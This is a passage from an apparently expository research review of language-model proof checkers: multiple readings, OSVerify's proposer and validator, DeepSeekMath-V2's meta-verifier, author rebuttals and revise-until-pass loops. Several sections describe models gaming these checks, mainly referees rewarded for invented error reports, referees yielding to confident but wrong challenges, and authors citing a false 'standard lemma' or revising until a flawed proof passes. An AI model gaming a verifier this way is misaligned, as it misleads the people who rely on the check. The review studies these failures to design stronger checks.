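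For example, one solution to a problem from the 2024 olympiad proved that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, then later used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof the two passages may be far apart, and a reader who only roughly remembers the earlier result may miss the error, whereas the rewritten version puts the passages side by side.

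The results depend on how hard the proofs are. On Hard2Verify, with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, the method found about as many wrong steps as ordinary reading did but flagged 28 per cent fewer correct steps. On the 100 research papers, it found more of the known errors than ordinary reading but still missed roughly 40 per cent. Neither splitting the proof nor checking the pieces separately is enough to explain the gain. The model did worse than the full method when Barkallah and colleagues had it grade the original steps one at a time, with or without the rest of the solution as context.

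The 16 First Proof solutions offer the clearest comparison between repeating a reading and changing it. GPT-5.5's ordinary reading found 54 per cent of the reported errors the first time, and repeating it added almost nothing. One run on the blocks found 66 per cent, with about the same share of valid objections, and more runs found 71 per cent of the errors. There were only 24 errors, so the rise from 54 to 66 per cent is about three errors and the rise from 66 to 71 per cent is about one.

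Rewriting can itself hide an error, because the model that translates the proof may correct a faulty step, and the referee will then check an argument that the author never gave. To save money, Barkallah and colleagues made only one translation of each First Proof solution and used it for every run, so no run could catch an error that the translation had removed.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, a different team, Nie, Ye and colleagues, tested votes based on pseudo-formalization, using GPT-OSS-120B on Hard2Verify. When they allowed at most 5 per cent of correct proofs to be rejected, these votes rejected 89.6 per cent of the flawed proofs, compared with 69.2 per cent for votes on the proof as written. When they allowed no correct proofs to be rejected, the pseudo-formal votes rejected no flawed proofs, because at least one correct proof drew as many objections as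 any flawed one.

Results from a related system suggest that such rewriting helps expose hidden assumptions and invented citations. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) turns a solution into a list of what is known at each stage and requires a stated justification for every change to the list: a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. An unstated assumption should then appear as an unsupported change. On 95 proofs with planted errors, judges who checked these changes caught 94.7 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for judges who read the whole solution. The advantage came from hidden assumptions (90.6 against 62.5 per cent) and invented citations (100 against 90 per cent). There was no difference for arithmetic mistakes and misapplied theorems, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, because those are equally visible in either format.

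They also compared the two methods on 185 expert-level questions. At similar precision, the methods failed mostly on different questions. Both failed on between 14 and 36 per cent of the questions where at least one of two methods failed. The methods were certifying answers rather than refereeing proofs, but the finding supports combining checks that are built differently over repeating the same one.

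### Do models from different companies miss the same errors?

In the mixed model, ten readings by one referee pass 8.7 per cent of flawed proofs. Suppose another company's model, which also finds a quarter of the errors hard, does five of the ten readings. If both models find the same errors hard, the figure stays at 8.7 per cent. If the errors each model finds hard are unrelated, it drops to 2.2 per cent, and the chance that an accepted proof is correct rises from 31 to 64 per cent.

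Outside mathematics, the evidence is mixed. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), models marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria. When a small classifier called Jev was confident but wrong, language models from three other companies gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 per cent of cases, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent.

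*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, found that models often make different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether research reports and coding work met stated requirements, and their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1 per cent for research and 20.6 per cent for coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. These overlaps may still be higher than chance would produce, because two judges that each err independently on a fifth of cases would share about 11 per cent of their combined errors.

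For proofs, the evidence is more indirect. *AdvancedMathBench* sorts the flawed proofs that two referees accepted by type of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, accepted 251, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. Faulty reasoning, such as unjustified leaps and circular arguments, made up 66 and 61 per cent respectively, and structural faults, such as incomplete arguments, 22 and 24 per cent. This could mean that the models share a weakness, or only that most flawed proofs in the collection have faults of these types. The counts don't show whether the two models accepted the same proofs.

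GPT-5.5's record shows that writing proofs well and checking them well are different skills. It failed to prove 94 problems, only two of them because of a structural fault, yet as a referee it missed 25 such faults in other proofs. A model from another company that writes strong proofs may therefore still miss the common errors when it referees.

Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. Naik and colleagues found that an ensemble of prompts tuned on an OpenAI model improved Alibaba's Qwen models on all three collections, and they infer that many of the failures come from the task of checking proofs, not from a particular model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports an extreme case in which twelve checks with models from Anthropic and OpenAI all passed a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture that contained an error.

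There is also some evidence for using a different model as referee, at least from the one that wrote the proof. *QED* (2026), an open-source system for research problems, first used the same model as author and referee, in separate calls. Its developers found that the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, and they moved to a more independent check, though they give no counts. In the panel run by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's model rejected the three proofs that Gemini approved, and ten of the twelve submitted proofs had come from a system built on Gemini. Xu and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether OpenAI's model helped because it was different, because it had not written the proofs, or because it provided another reading. Separating these explanations would require running each company's model many times on the same flawed proofs, some written by that company's models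 and some by others.

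## Can an author's reply remove false objections without removing true ones?

Methods that find more errors also tend to raise more objections to correct proofs, and under the all-pass rule one false objection is enough to reject a proof. Designers therefore add a step, which they call review or rebuttal, to address objections before they count. These names cover three different operations. The system may delete an objection after checking it, the author may argue against it, or the author may rewrite the passage so that the next reader understands it. Huang and Yang use both deletion and rewriting.

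### One theorem, two proofs

If n is an odd whole number, then n² − 1 is a multiple of 8. A correct but terse proof takes one sentence: n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4, and their product n² − 1 is a multiple of 8.

A flawed proof runs as follows. Both n − 1 and n + 1 are even, so their product is a multiple of 4. The product is also a multiple of 2, so it is a multiple of 4 × 2 = 8. The conclusion is true, but the last step is invalid, because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 2 but not of 8.

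Suppose a referee uses the number 12 to object to both proofs. It says that 12 is a counterexample to the last step of the flawed proof, which is true. It also says that the two even factors in the terse proof guarantee only a multiple of 4, since 2 × 6 = 12. This objection is false because the factors in the proof are consecutive even numbers, and 2 and 6 are not.

With deletion, a separate model call checks each objection against the proof. It should delete the objection that uses 2 and 6, because those numbers do not meet the terse proof's conditions. It should keep the objection that uses 12. A checker might wrongly delete that one because 12 does not equal n² − 1 for any odd n, but the flawed step relied only on divisibility by 4 and by 2, and 12 is divisible by both. Both deletions would be made on the grounds that the counterexample does not meet the conditions, so a checker can tell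 which deletion is correct only by working out which conditions the step used.

If the author argues instead, it can send the referee the same two remarks, and the referee decides whether to withdraw. An author's reply can add information that a second reading can't. Sun's checker, for example, lacked an unstated convention about Lie groups that an author could have supplied in a sentence. But authors are poor judges of their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tends to call it correct, even when a separate referee easily finds flaws. *DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system for reviewing research papers that uses exchanges between author and reviewer to filter out bad criticism. Its author agent contests every reported weakness,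 and the two sides have up to three rounds to settle it.

Rewriting changes the proof itself. The terse proof's author can write n − 1 = 2k and n + 1 = 2(k + 1) and add that one of k and k + 1 is even, which leaves little to misread. The same additions would fix the error in the flawed proof, so the true objection would no longer apply. But the flawed proof's author could instead defend the invalid step by adding that n = 3, 5 and 7 give 8, 24 and 48, all multiples of 8. The next referee would then read a longer proof whose added statements are all true but whose last step is still invalid.

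### What a reply does to the two error rates

A deletion step can only shorten the bug report. If the system rejects a proof whenever an objection survives, every proof that passed before still passes, and some that failed now pass as well. The false-rejection rate f can therefore only fall or stay the same, and the miss rate q can only rise or stay the same. If the step overturns a share s of the rejections of correct proofs and a share t of the rejections of flawed ones, then

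new f = f(1 − s) and new q = q + (1 − q)t.

The same formulas hold when the author replies with an argument, provided the referee raises no new objections after reading it. They do not cover rewriting the proof, which can fix a flawed proof or introduce an error into a correct one.

A flawed proof is accepted when the rebuttal step removes the last objection to it. Usually the step has removed a true objection by mistake, but the referee may have rejected the proof for a wrong reason, and the step was right to remove that reason. On VerifierBench, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's justified rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, so even a perfect rebuttal step would have let some flawed proofs through. If the step removes a true objection while another remains, the verdict doesn't change, but the author loses information about an error.

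The earlier example had a referee with q = 0.3 and f = 0.1, and 1,000 submitted proofs, of which 100 were correct. If deletion overturns 80 per cent of the false rejections and 10 per cent of the justified ones, f falls to 0.02 and q rises to 0.37. The table assumes independent readings and the all-pass rule.

| Procedure | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is correct |
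|---|---|---|---|
| Five readings | 59 | 2 | 96% |
| Five readings with deletion | 90 | 6 | 94% |
| Seven readings with deletion | 87 | 1 | 99% |

Deleting objections makes each pass weaker evidence that a proof is correct, since a pass now multiplies the odds by about 2.6 instead of 3. For a pass to become stronger evidence than before, the step would have to overturn false rejections at more than 21 times the rate of justified ones. A failed reading divides the odds by 7, so overturning it must multiply them by 21 just to match the odds after an ordinary pass. In the example the ratio is only 8. Deletion is still useful because reducing false rejections lets the system use more readings. Seven readings with deletion accept more correct proofs and fewer incorrect ones than five without. Real readings share errors, so the actual gain would be smaller, but the principle is to search more aggressively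 and then filter the results.

### OSVerify

Nie, Ye and colleagues built a referee on this principle called OSVerify, which they published in October 2026. It uses separate model calls to search for errors and to judge them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by one of its developers, compares it to a human referee who first suspects a step and then checks whether the suspicion is right.

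The search begins with the whole solution. A model then splits the text in two at a boundary it chooses, and splits each half again unless it is too small. At the usual depth this gives up to seven pieces, counting the whole. For each piece, a model call named the proposer receives the problem, the complete solution and the piece to concentrate on, and lists possible errors. For each one, it must quote the passage, describe the error and trace its effect on the final result. Nie, Ye and colleagues instruct the proposer to flag steps that the proof depends on and that a competent reader could not fill in by standard methods. If such a step clearly lacks justification, the proposer should lean towards flagging it, since a later call will check the objection.

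That later call, the validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, which it labels "not real", "minor" or "substantial". A real error is minor if the proof still holds, for instance because the text later corrects the error or never uses it. Under the validator's instructions, a false rejection is worse than a missed one, and it must check that a counterexample satisfies every relevant assumption of the claim under attack. This check would rule out the objection that 2 × 6 = 12. But a careless validator could also use it to dismiss the true objection to the flawed proof, on the grounds that 12 is not n² − 1.

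OSVerify runs the validator 16 times on each proposed error and counts the "substantial" answers. The proof's score is the highest count among its proposed errors, and the system rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold. One confirmed error is enough for rejection, so each additional false objection makes a correct proof more likely to be rejected. If a validator wrongly confirmed each false objection 2 per cent of the time, a correct proof with three such objections would have about a 6 per cent chance of rejection. On the 200 proofs of Hard2Verify, the proposer produced 672 distinct objections, a little over three per proof.

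Whether a gap counts as substantial also depends on the collection. For Hard2Verify, the validator must treat a missing argument as substantial if the result needs it and it isn't routine. For the First Proof research problems, where concise expert sketches are acceptable, a gap is minor as long as the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has verified a reason the route fails. Under that policy, a proof can pass with a difficult lemma left unproved.

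#### Is it easier to judge an error than a proof?

The method relies on the assumption that a model can judge a stated error more reliably than a whole proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B on the First Proof solutions, using 15 votes for each decision. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.68 for distinguishing flawed proofs from correct ones by votes to reject, and 0.90 for distinguishing substantial errors from insubstantial ones by votes to confirm.

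The two figures are not strictly comparable. People labelled the proofs, but another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the individual errors, so part of the higher figure may reflect agreement between two models. Many of the objections may also be easy to dismiss. The 0.90 excludes errors that the proposer never reported.

#### Gains at equal rates of false rejection

The benchmark results, which use labels for whole proofs, avoid these problems. The table gives the share of flawed proofs that each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of the correct ones. The voting method takes 16 votes on the whole proof.

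| Model and collection | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, Putnam | 58.1% | 82.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini, Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 85.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini, First Proof | 42.6% | 60.0% | not tested |

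If one submitted proof in ten were correct, an expert reading the Putnam proofs that passed would read seven for each correct one. OSVerify with GPT-OSS would cut that to about four, and the trained validator would cut it to two. On First Proof, the number would fall only from seven to five. Averaged over the three collections, OSVerify with GPT-OSS left an expert with 46 per cent fewer flawed proofs, and 57 per cent fewer after training.

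Some of these figures are unstable. The 70.4 per cent for Putnam had a standard deviation of 14 points when Nie, Ye and colleagues redrew the validator's votes. But OSVerify also did well in the more realistic test, where the threshold was set on other Putnam solutions. With a 5 per cent target, it rejected 45 of the 58 flawed solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones, whereas voting had rejected nothing.

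OSVerify makes many more calls than a single reading and uses roughly 190,000 tokens per Hard2Verify proof, about half of them for validation. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, and each method at its best settings within that budget, OSVerify rejected 86.2 per cent of the flawed solutions and voting rejected 41.4 per cent, so extra computation alone doesn't explain OSVerify's lead. Splitting the proof doesn't fully explain the lead either. Mahdavi and colleagues tried judging proofs step by step without validating the objections, and this did no better overall than judging the whole proof.

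The clearest evidence for the filtering step comes from adding it to other referees. With no false rejections allowed, votes based on pseudo-formalization rejected none of the flawed Hard2Verify proofs. Once the validator checked the objections, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose to 92.6 per cent. For a referee based on debate between several model instances, the share rose from 71.2 to 80.8 per cent.

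Adding validator votes also helped where adding votes on the whole proof had not. With no false rejections allowed on First Proof, increasing validator votes per objection from 10 to 30 raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 38.7 to 56.5 per cent for GPT-OSS, and from 13.6 to 52.3 per cent for GPT-5 mini. A correct proof may face several false objections, and with few votes, validators can easily confirm one of them too many times by chance.

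Neither an author's reply nor a better validator can catch errors that the proposer never reported. On Hard2Verify, according to Nie, Ye and colleagues, the untrained validator already confirmed about as much as the proposer's coverage allowed. Most of the roughly 15 per cent of flawed proofs that still passed must therefore have contained errors that the proposer did not report.

#### Training the validator

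The training set had 1,687 objections, each labeled true or false. The researchers labeled every objection to a correct proof false. They labeled an objection to a flawed proof true only if a validator with the reference solution called it substantial at least three times out of five, and they discarded the other objections to flawed proofs. They then trained GPT-OSS by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the label. For a false objection, either "not real" or "minor" earned the reward.

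Training helped most when no false rejections were allowed. Under that limit, the untrained validator rejected none of the flawed Putnam solutions and the trained one rejected 85.8 per cent. The training set included other Putnam problems, so improvement was easiest there. On First Proof, which was not used in training, the share rose from 50.4 to 57.8 per cent. Checking the labels made a fairly small difference. When the researchers instead treated every objection to a flawed proof as true, the results at the 5 per cent limit fell by 4.8 points on Putnam, 2.3 on First Proof and 0.6 on Hard2Verify.

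OSVerify deletes objections but has no author who replies. The validator decides from the problem, the proof and the objection alone.

### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek had introduced a similar check in November 2025, mainly as part of training. Shao and colleagues first trained a referee on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. The referee's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its mark and s was the experts' mark. A referee that marked a flawed proof correctly therefore got the full reward even if it had invented the errors it reported.

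To close it, they had experts rate the referee's reports and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the mark. They then multiplied the referee's old reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct mark with wholly invented reasons earned nothing. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself gave these ratings, and training had rewarded the referee for scoring well on them, so some of the rise would have occurred even if the reports had not really improved.

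Meta-verification can't find missed errors, because its instructions treat a report that found no faults as reasonable even if the proof has obvious ones. Like any step that only removes objections, it needs a separate penalty for omissions, which here comes from the reward for accurate marks.

Shao and colleagues also used the check to label new proofs without experts. They collected many reports on each proof and took a vote of several meta-verifications on every report that found a fault. They gave a proof the lowest reported mark if the votes upheld enough of the reports giving that mark, and full marks if the votes upheld no report of a fault. They set aside the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. The paper reports that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but it gives no figures.

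Training also rewards the author model for being candid about its own proof. The model has to append an assessment of the proof, and apart from a formatting check its reward is 0.76 times the proof's mark plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. For a proof marked 0, the total is 0.24 with a fully accurate assessment and 0 with a claim of perfection. For a proof marked 0.5, the totals are 0.62 and 0.50. This training might also make the model concede true objections more readily in a rebuttal, but Shao and colleagues did not test that.

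### Referees that give in

An argued reply works only if the referee withdraws false objections and keeps true ones. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested something close to this with eight language models and multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question and gave its reasoning, then received a conflicting answer from another model. Kim and Khashabi selected the cases so that about half of the first answers were correct. The table gives averages over the eight models for four ways of presenting the conflicting answer.

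| How the model met the conflicting answer | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers replaced by the challenger's |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, in a new prompt | 31% | 56% |
| As a follow-up, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a follow-up, with the answer only | 16% | 32% |
| As a follow-up, a bare "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% |

The challenges did some good, since in every condition the models gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, but the models also gave up many correct answers. More reasoning made a formal challenge more persuasive whether or not the challenge was right, and a casual assertion with no reasoning persuaded the models most. The quality of the argument also mattered, since successful challenges were on average better reasoned than failed ones. Kim and Khashabi noticed that the models seldom apologised for changing an answer. The models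 altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the challenge, so a referee's explanation for withdrawing an objection may not show whether the withdrawal was justified.

A correct first answer corresponds to a true objection from a referee. If the referee in the earlier example withdrew its objections after full replies at these average rates, f would fall from 0.10 to 0.03 and q would rise from 0.30 to 0.62. A pass would then multiply the odds by only 1.6. For a pass to become stronger evidence than it was without replies, the referee would have to withdraw false objections at more than 21 times the rate of true ones. The highest ratio for any model and any form of challenge was 4.4. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and members of the GPT-4 and Llama families, all well behind current ones, and the questions were not proofs, so these numbers are not direct estimates for current models refereeing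 proofs.

The way a reply is presented is easier to change than the model. The side-by-side comparison gave the best balance of the conditions tested, with a net gain of 24.6 points, compared with 21.1 when the full reply was sent as a follow-up. Kim and Khashabi recommend putting a dispute to a model as an evaluation in a new session. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) similarly reports that models that approve or deny customers' requests can favour an unverified claim when it arrives as a separate message. A proof-checking system could therefore give the objection and the reply together to a fresh validator, instead of asking the referee to reconsider.

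A fresh reader can still defer to a confident text. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of model judges on university-level proofs, one problem was to prove a false statement. Some solutions "proved" it by claiming that K[x, y], the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field K, is a principal ideal domain. In such a ring, every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element, but the ideal generated by x and y does not. Human graders gave these solutions no marks, while nearly all the leading model judges gave them at least 0.9 out of 1. On another problem with a faulty statement, judges deducted marks from solutions that pointed out the fault. These tests included no rebuttal, but an author who defends a broken step with an invented theorem would rely on the same weakness.

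Explicit instructions can help a judge model discount unverified claims. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a judge that at first accepted unverified quotations from a text as readily as verified ones. It gave unverified quotations less weight after the researchers explained the difference in the prompt and told it to take that difference into account. A theorem cited in a proof is like a quotation, and a validator would have to look it up and check its conditions.

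The closest experiment on refereeing is *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025), which had GPT-OSS-120B review machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR conference, with and without a rebuttal from an author agent. It compared the model's verdicts with the conference's decisions. After the rebuttal, the reviewers wrongly rejected fewer papers and wrongly accepted more, as the formulas for f and q predict, and their overall agreement with the decisions fell. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models deferred to the author. The author agent could also promise new experiments or a code release. Such promises may be a fair reason to accept a paper, but they have no equivalent in a proof.

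Rewriting a paper can raise its score from a model reviewer without answering all the reviewer's criticisms. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers gave papers higher scores after revision. It also compared 22 originals with their revisions by hand, and the revisions had dealt with 81 of the 174 issues that rewriting could have resolved.

### How rebuttals change human reviewers' scores

Human reviewers change their minds less often than the models in these experiments, though the situations differ too much for a direct comparison. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 29.7 per cent of reviews had a different overall score after the rebuttal. Most changes were half a point, and only 5.5 per cent of reviews changed by more than that.

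*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined two years of reviews from the conference Sahu and colleagues used. Rebuttals mattered mainly for borderline papers, and about 20 per cent of accepted papers probably benefited from a score increase. Precise replies backed by evidence were associated with score increases, while vague or defensive ones had little effect. But the best predictors of a change were the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores, so some reviewers moved closer to the other reviewers' scores rather than responding to the author's argument.

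Neither study can show whether the changes were right, because nobody knows the correct score for a conference paper. A reviewer who raises a score may have withdrawn a mistaken criticism or given up a sound one. Proofs are better for studying this question because experts can usually tell whether an objection is true.

### The missing experiment

Even so, no published study appears to isolate the effect of an author's reply in a proof-checking loop. Huang and Yang did not report runs with and without their review of the bug report, or with and without the instruction to rewrite passages that the referee had misunderstood. The OSVerify results measure the effect of adding a validator, but the author takes no part in the process.

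A suitable test would start with proofs and a list of objections that experts have marked true or false. One group of validators would judge each objection without seeing a reply, a second would also see the author's honest reply, and a third would instead see a reply written to defend the proof whether or not the objection was true. The researchers would report separately how often each group dropped true and false objections, because a single accuracy figure would not show the trade-off. They would need several hundred true objections to tell a 5 per cent loss from a 10 per cent one. The referee in the earlier example rejects 70 per cent of flawed proofs, so losing 10 per cent of true objections instead of 5 per cent would let through another 3.5 per cent of flawed proofs at each reading.

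## Does revising a proof until it passes weaken the check?

A miss rate is the chance that a checker passes a single flawed proof. A proof-writing system checks many drafts and reports whichever one passes, so even a low miss rate matters if enough of those drafts are flawed.

Suppose a problem is too hard for the author model and every draft is flawed. If each reading independently misses the flaw 30 per cent of the time, a flawed draft passes all five readings 0.24 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 such drafts passes is 1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)¹⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. With the mixture of easy and hard errors, a flawed draft passes 14.8 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is 80 per cent.

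Both figures hold only if each draft makes a separate mistake, but drafts by one model often share an error. If all ten drafts contain the same error, the chance that at least one passes, averaged over problems, drops from 80 to 25 per cent. On three quarters of the problems, the referee almost always catches the error. On the rest, the error is harder to spot and each draft passes 59 per cent of the time, so the system almost always returns a wrong proof. Shared errors therefore make false acceptances rarer overall but concentrate them on the problems with hard-to-spot errors.

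Attempts by real models are far from independent. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from a set of 128 competition problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 per cent of them. Based on the measured solve rates, ten attempts would solve only 61 per cent, because there are 44 problems that the model almost never solves.

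After a rejection, a system can write a fresh proof, read the same text again or revise it, and these affect the check differently.

### Writing a fresh proof

On a single problem, the number of fresh drafts doesn't change how far to trust an accepted one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that a draft is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. A system that writes N independent drafts and picks one of the accepted ones at random returns a correct proof with probability

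(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor, the share of accepted drafts that are correct, does not change with N. In the mixed example, where one draft in ten is correct, this share is 31 per cent whether the system writes one draft or a hundred. The second factor, the chance that at least one draft passes, grows with N.

When problems differ in difficulty, however, the number of drafts is evidence about whether the accepted draft is correct. Suppose the author gets half of its drafts right on half of the problems, and one in 100 on the others. The referee again passes 59 per cent of correct drafts and 14.8 per cent of flawed ones, and the system stops at the first accepted draft.

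| First accepted draft | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 1st | 58% |
| 2nd | 53% |
| 3rd | 48% |
| 5th | 36% |
| 11th | 12% |

If a proof passes only after several drafts, that suggests the problem is hard, and 96 per cent of accepted proofs on the hard problems are wrong. If returning a wrong proof does as much harm as returning a correct one does good, the system should give up after two failed drafts, even if further drafts took no time or computing power.

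Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in computer programs. They had models write many programs for each task, sometimes 200 or more, checked them with a standard set of tests, and used a larger hidden set to find wrong programs among those that passed. When there was a penalty for a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. Weak models also produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they had.

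*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for mathematical reasoning. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a response passed, and human experts rechecked a sample of the accepted responses. The more attempts a problem needed, the larger the share of accepted responses that were wrong. Language models that rechecked the accepted responses underestimated this share.

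A proof should come with a record of how many drafts preceded it. Luong and colleagues made up to 100 runs and stopped as soon as one returned a solution. In August 2025, Yang and Huang changed their code's default so that all runs finish and the program reports how many succeeded. A proof from the only successful run in ten deserves more suspicion than one from a problem on which most runs succeed. But a high success rate is only weakly reassuring, because the runs may all have made the same hard-to-detect error.

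### Reading the same text again

In the Huang and Yang loop, any failed reading resets the count of passes to zero. *VeriMath* (2026), which describes a system for writing school mathematics questions, uses the same rule and requires three passes in a row. The reset makes the rule strict if the author really changes the text after each failure. But if the author disputes the objection and changes only a few words, the referee is in effect reading the same proof again.

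A text that passes half of its readings has a 3 per cent chance of passing the first five. Over 30 readings, the maximum in one run of the code, it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing five in a row at some point. Revision loops return to earlier texts. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) studies systems that translate ordinary statements into formal ones and revise the translation until it passes. On one collection, the share of steps that produced a new version fell from 99.1 per cent to 39.2 per cent by the second step.

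Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, found a proof that had probably passed by luck. They ran the Huang and Yang code on the 30 advanced problems from Luong and colleagues, and the automatic grader gave zero to one of the accepted proofs, which had passed five readings in a row. When they gave the same text to the same referee 20 more times, it passed only six. At that rate, a text would pass five readings in a row about once in 400 tries. Twenty readings give only a rough estimate of the rate, but even if the true rate were 54 per cent, five straight passes would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

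### Revising where the referee objects

Luck explains how that proof got five passes, but not why the referee accepted it at all. The problem asked for all functions satisfying an equation. The proof showed that 1/x was the only possible injective solution (one that never takes the same value twice), and it included an admission that non-injective solutions had not been ruled out. When the referee passed the proof, it had apparently checked the partial results but not whether they solved the problem. When Dang and colleagues deleted the admission and ran the referee 20 more times, it rejected the proof every time.

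Huang and Yang tell the author model to present partial results when it can't finish, and the referee model to check every step. A correct partial result satisfies both instructions without solving the problem, and revising until something passes will tend to produce such results. A simple fix here is to have the referee also check whether the text proves the stated result.

Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for the general pattern, in which revision converges on a wrong proof that both the author and the referee judge basically correct. The bug report contributes by showing the author which passage to change. In the earlier flawed proof about n² − 1, for example, the author could correct the invalid step, or replace it by citing a "standard lemma" that the product of two even numbers is always a multiple of 8. The lemma is false, since 2 × 6 = 12, but a referee that checks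 the argument but not its citations will now pass the proof.

Revising a proof until it passes can hide an error even if the author doesn't intend to deceive. If the author tries several changes and the system keeps whatever passes, it keeps changes that hide an error along with changes that fix it.

Revision can also damage a correct text, so a false objection puts a correct proof at risk. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* reports that, in a manual check on a collection of mathematical statements, revision raised the share of correct translations from 52 to 60 per cent and made no correct translation wrong. On a collection of everyday sentences, the third revision step corrected nothing and lowered the share from 64 to 63 per cent.

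Dang and colleagues try to get out of a cognitive well by having a model extract the claims on which a stalled proof depends. Fresh model calls then try to prove each claim and its negation without seeing the rest of the proof. If a call proves the negation, the author learns that the approach is wrong, which a list of local objections might never reveal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55 per cent on the advanced problems. It scored 34.3 per cent without this step, even though it could use as many tokens on each problem as the full system had needed on its hardest problem.

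The evidence that the surrounding proof misleads the model is weaker. Dang and colleagues had the model try to settle 73 claims both in isolation and with two earlier drafts of the whole solution. It settled 30 in isolation and 25 with the drafts. They emphasise that 20 of the 30 claims settled in isolation were not settled with the drafts. But the totals imply that 15 of the other 43 claims were settled only with the drafts, so most of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. "Settled" also meant only that the system's own referee gave the argument at least five points out of seven.

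### When the gain from revision is larger

Revision also produces more correct proofs. For example, selecting among bad drafts couldn't have produced the Huang and Yang pipeline's large gain on the university competition. Whether accepted proofs become more trustworthy depends on how much revision helps correct proofs pass compared with flawed ones.

Let p be the share of fresh drafts that are correct and B the chance that a flawed fresh draft passes. Call the same quantities p′ and B′ for revised drafts, and assume that correct drafts pass equally often in both groups. By Bayes' rule, an accepted revised draft is more likely to be correct than an accepted fresh one if

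[p′ / (1 − p′)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)] > B′ / B.

In words, revision must multiply the odds that a draft is correct by more than it multiplies the pass rate of flawed drafts.

In the mixed example, p is 10 per cent and B is 14.8 per cent. If revision raises the share of correct drafts to 20 per cent, the odds that a draft is correct rise by a factor of 2.25. If 40 per cent of the remaining flawed drafts have hard errors, up from 25 per cent, flawed drafts pass 1.6 times as often, and an accepted proof is correct 38 per cent of the time instead of 31. If the share with hard errors reaches 60 per cent, flawed drafts pass 2.4 times as often, and an accepted proof is correct only 29 per cent of the time. The system returns more correct proofs in both cases, but in the second the number of wrong proofs it returns grows by a larger proportion.

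Most drafts with hard errors pass the first five readings and are not returned to the author, so only about 12 per cent of the rejected flawed drafts have a hard error. Revision would therefore have to hide many errors before flawed revised drafts became harder to catch than flawed fresh ones. This is most likely on problems the author can't solve, because it has no correct step to replace the faulty one. In the test by Luong and colleagues, the whole pipeline raised the score on newly written problems by less than two points, so there was little improvement to offset any errors it hid.

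Deciding when to stop revising a proof therefore requires a stricter referee than ordinary grading does. Dang and colleagues compared two graders on IMO-GradingBench, counting six or seven points as a pass.

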